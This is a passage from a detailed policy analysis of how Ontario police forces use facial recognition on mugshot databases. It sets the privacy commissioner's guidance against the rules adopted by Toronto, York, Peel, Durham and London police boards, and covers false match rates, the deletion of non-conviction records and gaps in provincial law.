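The IPC recommends using these searches only to identify people reasonably suspected of a serious offence, but it defines "serious crime" to include every indictable offence and every hybrid offence. A hybrid offence is one that the Crown can prosecute either by indictment or as a summary offence. Theft of property worth $5,000 or less is a hybrid offence under the Criminal Code, so the definition covers shoplifting. Therrien had told MPs he was "not sure that facial recognition should be used for common theft", given the risks to privacy and other rights.

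The IPC took the definition from the Identification of Criminals Act, which determines whom police may photograph after a charge, not whether a crime justifies searching everyone in the database. Oddly, the definition would also let police use facial recognition to find a shoplifter, even though the purge rule would remove the shoplifter's record from the database if the Crown then prosecuted the case as a summary offence.

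A board could set a stricter standard, since the IPC also says a programme must be necessary and proportionate. The joint statement mentions jurisdictions that allow some investigative uses only for violent crimes or for crimes with minimum prison sentences. But an Ontario force that wants to search for shoplifters can cite the IPC's glossary in support.

### From probe image to investigative lead

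Under the guidance, only trained operators run searches and review the results. An investigator with a shop camera still of a robber's face would send it to an operator, who would first check it against the force's minimum standards for pixel density, lighting and how much of the face is visible. The IPC advises against using artists' sketches, composite drawings or photographs of lookalikes, since facial recognition performs poorly on composites and may point to the wrong person. Operators should also avoid altering the still unless they have a good reason, such as blurring bystanders, and should record any changes they make.

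The system then returns the candidates that meet the threshold. The IPC doesn't recommend a particular threshold, because the right one depends on the programme, but it asks forces to consider groups with high false positive rates when they set it. The operator compares the faces, can overrule the software, and decides whether any candidate is a reasonable possibility. The force logs the probe image, the threshold, the system's output, the likelihood of a match, and the operator's name and decision. Anything sent back to the investigator is only an investigative lead. The joint guidance adds that the reviewer and the investigator should be different people, to guard against confirmation bias, and that reviewers need enough time to judge the number of candidates they receive.

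If the search finds nobody, the force should destroy the still once the person is no longer a suspect or the image is no longer relevant to the case. The outer limit is 30 days after the investigation closes or after a final decision that police collected the image unlawfully. Forces may keep images longer if the law or the administration of justice requires it, or if they strictly need them for testing. The 30-day period doesn't start while a case remains open, so police could keep a still from an unsolved robbery for years.

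### How many candidates will be wrong?

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that wrongly score as a match. Multiplying it by the number of images gives the expected number of false candidates per search. With 1,000,000 images and a false match rate of one in a million, a search returns about one false candidate on average, and roughly 63% of searches return at least one, assuming that errors are independent. At a rate of one in 100,000, a search returns about ten on average. If the robber has never been arrested, every candidate the search returns is wrong.

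These rates are only illustrative. In *Kawall*, the search returned 193 candidates, so if each was a different person, at least 192 were not the person police were looking for. That doesn't make the software defective, because police may deliberately set a loose threshold and rely on people to narrow the list. But it puts a heavy burden on the reviewer, who has to reject nearly every candidate.

The IPC warns that facial recognition is more likely to misidentify women and racialised people, citing a report by the Citizen Lab and the University of Toronto. It also warns that performance tends to decline with images more than five years old, citing a *New Scientist* article. Both warnings are fair, but products differ a great deal, and a force cannot learn from either one the error rate of the system it is buying. The joint guidance is more practical. It suggests that police write a vendor's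 ranking in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) into their purchasing requirements, and that they stop using a system if testing reveals meaningful differences in error rates between groups. The IPC recommends regular testing but does not repeat the advice to stop using such a system.

Results from live cameras can look much better. According to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*, the Metropolitan Police in England scanned more than three million faces in a year and counted 12 false alerts, or about one for every 250,000 faces. But live cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, and police have a reason to set a strict threshold because an alert may lead officers to stop someone on the spot. The figure shows that false alerts can be rare under those conditions, but it can't be used to estimate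 how often an Ontario force's mugshot search will produce the wrong name.

American cases show why treating matches only as leads may not be enough. The American Civil Liberties Union has counted 15 known cases of misidentification like the one described in Global News' *Florida man sues police over false arrest linked to facial recognition error* (2026). In Kentucky, police jailed a man in 2024 over a cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He alleges in his lawsuit that the force's policy already treated facial recognition only as a source of leads. If his allegations are right, the detective failed to follow a sound policy. In November 2026 a federal judge let the suit proceed, ruling that an uncorroborated match cannot justify an arrest (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026).

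### Checks on the whole programme

The IPC's remaining recommendations would help a board catch such failures. Before running even a pilot, a force should complete a privacy impact assessment (PIA), share the results with its board and publish the report or a summary. The PIA should consider everyone in the database, including people the system never returns as candidates, because each search compares the probe image with all of them. The force should also consult the public before the pilot, particularly communities that police have disproportionately targeted. Forces that skipped this consultation should still hold one.

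The pilot should have a time limit and clear goals. It should test whether the threshold is right, whether staff follow the procedures and interpret matches correctly, and whether the results show bias. The force should publish its findings before full implementation.

Some forces want to pool their mugshots. Halton's police, for example, joined a shared database of 1.6 million images, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia facial recognition goes live for Canadian regional police service*. The IPC recommends limiting joint databases to Ontario forces until Canada has a clear legal framework for facial recognition. It also recommends that partners carry out a joint PIA, sign an information-sharing agreement and purge their records before combining them. A force that only runs a search for another should get a written request and require the other force to delete the results once it no longer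 needs them.

Once a programme is running, internal or external experts should audit it every year for compliance with the law and with its own policies, including the purge rule. The board should also review its effectiveness every year and publish statistics on:

- the size and demographic makeup of the database, including how many non-conviction, summary-offence and youth records it holds;
- the number and nature of searches, including those for other forces;
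- the leads that resulted, and the charges and convictions that followed from them.

The list does not include the number of people police investigated because of a false match. Forces could partly work this out, since operators must log which candidates they rejected or passed on, and investigators would learn which leads were wrong. Without this number, a board that sees how often searches helped solve cases would not know how often they led police to investigate the wrong person.

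## How police boards have acted since January 2024

On 10 January 2024, Kosseim sent the Toronto Police Services Board an advance copy of the mugshot guidance. The next day, the Board was due to discuss a report on five AI systems its police already used: the mugshot search, a fingerprint matching system, two licence plate readers, and BriefCam, which searches video. The Service had rated the mugshot search high risk and the other four low risk.

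In her covering letter, *Update on the Implementation of the Board's Policy* (2024), Ontario Information and Privacy Commissioner Kosseim asked the Board to take more time to review the mugshot search. She was worried that it might finish the review the next day without considering her office's guidance. Her office had given the Board and the Service a draft of the guidance in the spring of 2023 and had used many of their comments. A delay would also let the Service complete audits that the Chief had discussed, which would cover the controls on the mugshot search and how the Service destroys non-conviction records.

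The Ontario Human Rights Commission wrote to the Board on the same day, in *Approval of high-risk technologies under the Toronto Police Services Board's Policy* (2024). It objected on the basis of the Board's own policy, which binds the Chief and requires a plan to pause existing high-risk tools and seek approval to continue using them. The Commission knew of no public assessment of the mugshot search and no plan to pause it. It could not tell whether the report was meant to satisfy the policy's requirement, but thought the published material was insufficient if so.

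### What the Board decided

On 11 January 2024, the Toronto Police Services Board amended its definition of AI, dropping the clause that covered any technology needing a privacy impact assessment. The Board's *Police Board to hold Hybrid Public meeting on January 11, 2024* (2024) explains that the change was proposed because the Service had found that the broad definition caught no relevant tool that the core definition missed, and a narrower one would save resources.

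Kosseim did not oppose the change, but she warned that a software update can add AI to a product without its users knowing. She asked the Service to recheck such products regularly. The Toronto Police Services Board's amended policy treats an existing product as new AI once AI transforms it, but sets no schedule for checking products the Service has classed as non-AI.

The public record is much less clear about the mugshot search. In June 2026 the Toronto Police Service still listed the system, NEC's NeoFace Reveal, as a high-risk technology in its online inventory. The entry mentions no pause, no completed assessment and no approval by the Board. Under the policy, the Service must post every report the Chief makes to the Board about a high-risk tool. The entry contains no such report, so the public can't tell whether the Service ever paused the search or sought approval.

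It is also hard for outsiders to tell the status of the procedure for assessing AI. In 2022, the IPC's adviser told MPs that this procedure could fill gaps in the policy. The Toronto Police Services Board (2024) listed a new Service Procedure 17-14, on AI technology, on its agenda for 31 May. Two years later, the Service still described the procedure on its website as under development.

The Service argues that its mugshot search is tightly controlled. Two trained analysts may use it, the database contains only lawfully obtained booking photographs, and investigators must independently confirm a match. The Service documents the results and discloses its use of the system to prosecutors. In September 2023, Chief Myron Demkiw called facial recognition "a valuable tool for investigators" while acknowledging community concerns about improper use and surveillance.

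These controls follow some of the IPC's advice. The Service also says that, to reduce bias, the software compares only images. That addresses neither unequal error rates nor the effect of over-policing on the database. The inventory lists the information NeoFace collects as "None", which omits faceprints. The IPC generally counts faceprints as newly collected information.

### The four low-risk ratings

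Kosseim argued that none of the other four systems could reasonably be called low risk under the Board's own policy. The policy rates a tool as high risk if police could use it to help identify people for arrest, detention or questioning, or if it links biometrics to personal information. A tool can be low risk only if it fits none of the higher categories. In her view, all four systems met the first test and fingerprint matching also met the second. She asked the Board to require the Service to raise the ratings or reassess the tools.

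Her argument is strongest for fingerprints. The Service describes its fingerprint system in almost the same terms as NeoFace, with a fixed algorithm proposing candidates and a trained person comparing them. The official who led the drafting of the policy told MPs that anything using facial recognition "or other biometrics" was high risk, according to a parliamentary transcript on openparliament.ca. The policy's text makes no exception for fingerprints. Police could reply that fingerprinting is long established and that federal law expressly authorises it, which would be good reasons to amend the policy.

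It is less clear whether the policy covers the plate readers, because a match identifies a vehicle rather than its driver. But the patrol car system is used to find stolen vehicles and missing persons, and an officer who stops a stolen car will question whoever is inside. The policy's wording seems broad enough to cover that. The Service says the patrol car system, which is in a pilot phase, does not keep readings of plates that are not on its list.

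BriefCam's rating may depend on which features Toronto uses. The Service says the software flags objects and reads licence plates in video. According to Biometric Update's *BriefCam video search with limited facial recognition licensed by Canadian police force*, which is about police in Thunder Bay, the product also includes "very, very limited" facial recognition. If Toronto used that feature, the biometric test would apply too.

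All four ratings were still low in June 2026. By then the Service had added another tool rated low-risk, TNET, which it was testing on non-emergency calls. TNET gathers basic information, helps determine whether a caller needs a human operator, and transfers the caller to 9-1-1 if it detects an emergency. The policy bans AI that could slow an operator's reaction in a life-threatening situation. If TNET missed an emergency, the caller could wait longer for a person, so the low rating needs a good explanation.

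Members of the public can challenge a rating through the Board's website. The Board's Executive Director must then tell the Board if a tool has probably received too low a rating. However, the Executive Director also brought the original ratings to the Board.

### How many mugshots show people who were never convicted?

Kosseim wrote that "tens or even hundreds of thousands" of Toronto's mugshots might belong to people with no conviction and no outstanding charges. She based this on the 1.5 million photographs in the database in May 2019 and on a figure from *From Impact to Action*, the Ontario Human Rights Commission's December 2023 report on anti-Black racism in the Toronto Police Service. According to that report, 68% of charges in Ontario in 2018–19 were stayed or withdrawn.

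The two numbers can't be multiplied to give an estimate of about a million photographs, because the 68% is a share of charges across the province in one year, not of people or photographs in Toronto. Many people face several charges at once, and prosecutors may withdraw some in return for a guilty plea to another. If a person faced three charges and each had an independent 68% chance of being stayed or withdrawn, the chance of all three ending that way would be about 31%. This is only an illustration, because charges from one arrest aren't independent. Someone whose latest charge was withdrawn may also have an older conviction, and the database may hold several photographs of the same person.

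Kosseim's estimate is much lower than a million. Thirty thousand photographs would be 2% of the database, and 200,000 would be about 13%. Both figures seem plausible given how often charges end without a conviction, but neither was measured. The Service could replace the estimate with a count by checking its photographs against court outcomes.

The Commission also found that Black people faced charges at a disproportionately high rate and were overrepresented in cases where charges were withdrawn. Their cases were less likely than those of White people to lead to conviction. Black residents are therefore likely overrepresented among the people without a conviction who remain in the database. Biometric Update's *Delete non-convicts records from police biometric database* reported that the Commission made more than 100 recommendations, including the removal of photographs and fingerprints when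 charges do not lead to a conviction. Kosseim agreed and suggested a deadline, such as one year after the final disposition.

### Deletion still depends on a request

Toronto's published rules still did not require an automatic purge in June 2026, although the IPC's target was January 2025. The governing policy is the Toronto Police Services Board's *Destruction of Adult Fingerprints, Photographs and Records of Disposition* (2007), which the Board last amended in 2010. It requires the Chief to destroy non-conviction records only "upon written request", once any appeals are over or a year after a stay. The Toronto Police Service's *Fingerprint Photograph Destruction* page gave the same rule in June 2026. The Service may have deleted some records on its own initiative, but neither document requires it to.

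The policy also lets police refuse a request if the person's file contains an alleged offence from the Criminal Code's list for DNA orders, or if there are compelling public interest reasons. The first ground applies even if a court has acquitted the person of that offence, though the Service must consider mitigating factors and offer a review. An exception this broad is hard to reconcile with the IPC's view that police may refuse such requests only in exceptional circumstances.

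The disagreement is old. The IPC commented on a proposed policy with the same title in its *Submission from the Information & Privacy Commissioner/Ontario* (2007), seven months before the Toronto board approved its version.

Other forces also leave it to individuals to ask for their records to be destroyed. In *Requests & Appeals*, Peel Regional Police invites adults with no criminal record to apply if they were arrested but not convicted. The Windsor Police Service's *Destruction of Fingerprint & Photograph Records* states that police have no legal obligation to destroy the records. Windsor accepts one request per person, excludes offences such as murder and sex offences, and requires that the person had never been fingerprinted before. The IPC considers that people have a common law right to ask for deletion, so Windsor is disputing the law as well as refusing the IPC's advice.

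### The shared system in York, Peel and Halton

York and Peel police began using a joint mugshot search on 27 May 2024, four months after the IPC published its guidance, and Halton's police joined later. The software comes from the French company Idemia. Peel's deputy chief, Nick Milinovich, said in insauga's *Police to use facial recognition in Brampton and Mississauga investigations* that the system would make mugshot searches faster, with less human error. The forces also argue that criminals cross municipal borders and that sharing a system saves money.

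The IPC advised on the programme, but the available descriptions of its role come from the police, and nothing they describe amounts to IPC approval. York Regional Police's *Facial recognition tech enhances investigations* says the two forces consulted the IPC while researching best practices. Peel Regional Police's *Privacy and Technology* says the IPC "extensively reviewed" the programme and the force incorporated its feedback. York Regional Police's *Facial Recognition Technology* says only that the IPC's guidance was carefully considered in writing the rules.

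The detailed rules are in Peel Regional Police's *Use of the Facial Recognition System* (2024), a directive that took effect on 8 May. They follow the IPC closely in some places and depart from it in others.

| Subject | IPC's guidance | Peel's directive |
|---|---|---|
| Offences | Indictable and hybrid offences | Any federal criminal offence |
| People police may search for | Those reasonably suspected | Suspects and "persons of interest"; victims and witnesses only in emergencies |
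| Composite drawings | Avoid them | One section allows only photographs and video stills; another lists composite drawings |
| Unmatched probe images | Delete when no longer relevant, and within 30 days of the case closing | Similar limits, with an audit of images held for over 12 months |
| Checking a match | Trained operator | Trained analyst, with peer review by another |
| Non-conviction records | Purge before launch and every year | Delete under each force's retention rules or on request |

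The "person of interest" category is the most significant departure in whom police may search for. The directive defines a person of interest as someone who warrants investigation but against whom there is not yet enough evidence to suggest guilt, which is a lower standard than reasonable suspicion. Police also keep unmatched probe images in a pool that later searches can use, so an unidentified person of interest could remain searchable while the case stays open.

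Some of Peel's safeguards are strong. A second analyst must review possible matches, and officers must not treat a match as grounds for an arrest. The system must not connect to live video. Analysts must delete images of victims and witnesses immediately after the search. The directive requires internal audits and monthly reports on emergency use, but not the public statistics that the IPC wanted.

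Both forces say that they waited until the technology was reliable and that Idemia ranked first for accuracy in NIST tests. Rankings vary by test and over time. By July 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Ottawa police take first steps towards using Idemia facial recognition* (2026), Idemia's latest algorithm had the fourth-lowest rate of missed matches in two tests on 12 million mugshots. NIST measured this at a setting where 0.3% of searches for people outside the database returned a false match. That is a good result, but the images used for the searches were also mugshots. Police often start with a still from a security camera, which may be of much lower quality.

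Critics objected to more than accuracy. *Evolving police tech or a 'slippery slope?'* (Fagan, 2024) reported experts' concerns that the programme would contribute to over-policing of minority groups and violate privacy. In Global News' *As police increasingly use facial recognition technology calls grow for regulations*, York police said they would obtain images lawfully, either with a camera owner's cooperation or through a court order. Kate Robertson of the Citizen Lab replied that she knew of no Canadian force that asks a judge before using facial recognition itself. Both statements can be true, because a court order to seize a video does not necessarily authorise police to search a million faces for the person in it.

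The network is still growing. On 22 June 2026, Ottawa's police board approved the first phase of joining it, at a projected cost of $1.26 million over five years. Five analysts would have access. The first phase includes a privacy impact assessment, public consultation and legal reviews, as the IPC recommends before a pilot. But the force planned to pay a $150,000 deposit in 2026, so it may commit money before it knows the results of these steps. Joining would at least keep the database within Ontario, in line with the IPC's advice.

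### AI policies in Durham, York, London and Peel

The Durham Regional Police Service Board has the simplest rule. Under its *Use of Artificial Intelligence* policy (2024), the Chief needs the Board's approval before adopting or using any AI. This clearly covers free trials like those through which Clearview reached Ontario police. The policy also requires a review of existing tools, consultation with communities before approval, a public registry and a public annual report. It has no risk tiers, so facial recognition and routine office software go through the same approval process. It also doesn't explain how to measure the "serious risk" that would rule a tool out, a gap that was also one of Kosseim's main concerns about Toronto's draft. The Board reviewed the policy in November 2025.

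The York Regional Police Service Board adopted its *Artificial Intelligence Technology Policy* (2026) on 18 February 2026, 21 months after York's police started using facial recognition. The policy has four risk classes and requires the Board's approval for the top two. The Chief must assess a tool before acquiring it, even if it is free. Requests for approval must include the findings of a privacy impact assessment and any analysis the IPC requires. York's definition of bias is also closer than Toronto's to the IPC's. It covers unfair output that disadvantages people and says such output "can originate" from flawed data or algorithms, without clearly requiring a critic to prove that it did.

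The York policy is less clear about tools that police already use. It bans existing tools that pose a serious risk but sets no deadline for finding them. Unlike Toronto's policy, it doesn't require police to pause their use of high-risk tools. The Chief must keep a registry that gives each tool's risk level, so someone will have to rate the existing ones. Neither York nor Durham created the anonymous whistleblower channel that Kosseim had proposed for Toronto.

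London's police board also adopted rules in 2026. According to Global News' *London police latest Ontario force to introduce artificial intelligence framework*, the rules require "meaningful human oversight", proportionate use and an annual report on compliance and risk. Staff expected the public might see only a summary, because parts of the report could be sensitive. Kosseim had suggested a similar compromise for Toronto's risk assessments.

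The Peel Police Service Board was still preparing its first AI policy in April 2026. It had held three public consultations the previous autumn, which it described in *Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026). The report calls for a public registry, annual external audits, mandatory privacy assessments and a way for people to seek redress. These proposals are close to the IPC's advice and in some respects go beyond it. The Board presented the consultations as a way to hear from residents before police adopted new AI tools, but Peel's officers had already been using facial recognition for more than a year.

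### The law by December 2026

Bill 194, the Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, amended FIPPA to require some public bodies to carry out privacy assessments and report privacy breaches, according to Lexpert's *Ontario privacy commissioner highlights FIPPA, MFIPPA reforms in 2025 annual report*. These amendments apply to the Ontario Provincial Police but do not by themselves bind the forces in Toronto, York or Peel, because MFIPPA governs municipal police. Any equivalent duty for those forces would have to come from reforms to MFIPPA, which Lexpert also mentions.

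The IPC has continued to ask for binding rules on AI. In June 2025, its *Information and Privacy Commissioner urges government to close regulatory gaps* criticised the use of AI "without clear rules or oversight". Lexpert's *Ontario privacy commissioner asks province to fill legislative gaps* reported that Kosseim wanted independent oversight of AI across the public sector. A Global News report on London found that the province still had no framework for police AI, which left each board to set its own rules.

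In October 2026 the Law Commission of Ontario recommended a broad framework for AI in criminal justice. It warned that people would otherwise face more police surveillance and more privacy violations, Law360 Canada reported in *Ontario urged to regulate AI use in criminal justice sector*. The shared mugshot system is a practical argument for provincial rules, because York's board has no authority over Peel's police. If York police photograph someone who is later acquitted and never asks for deletion, analysts in Peel can keep searching that photograph.
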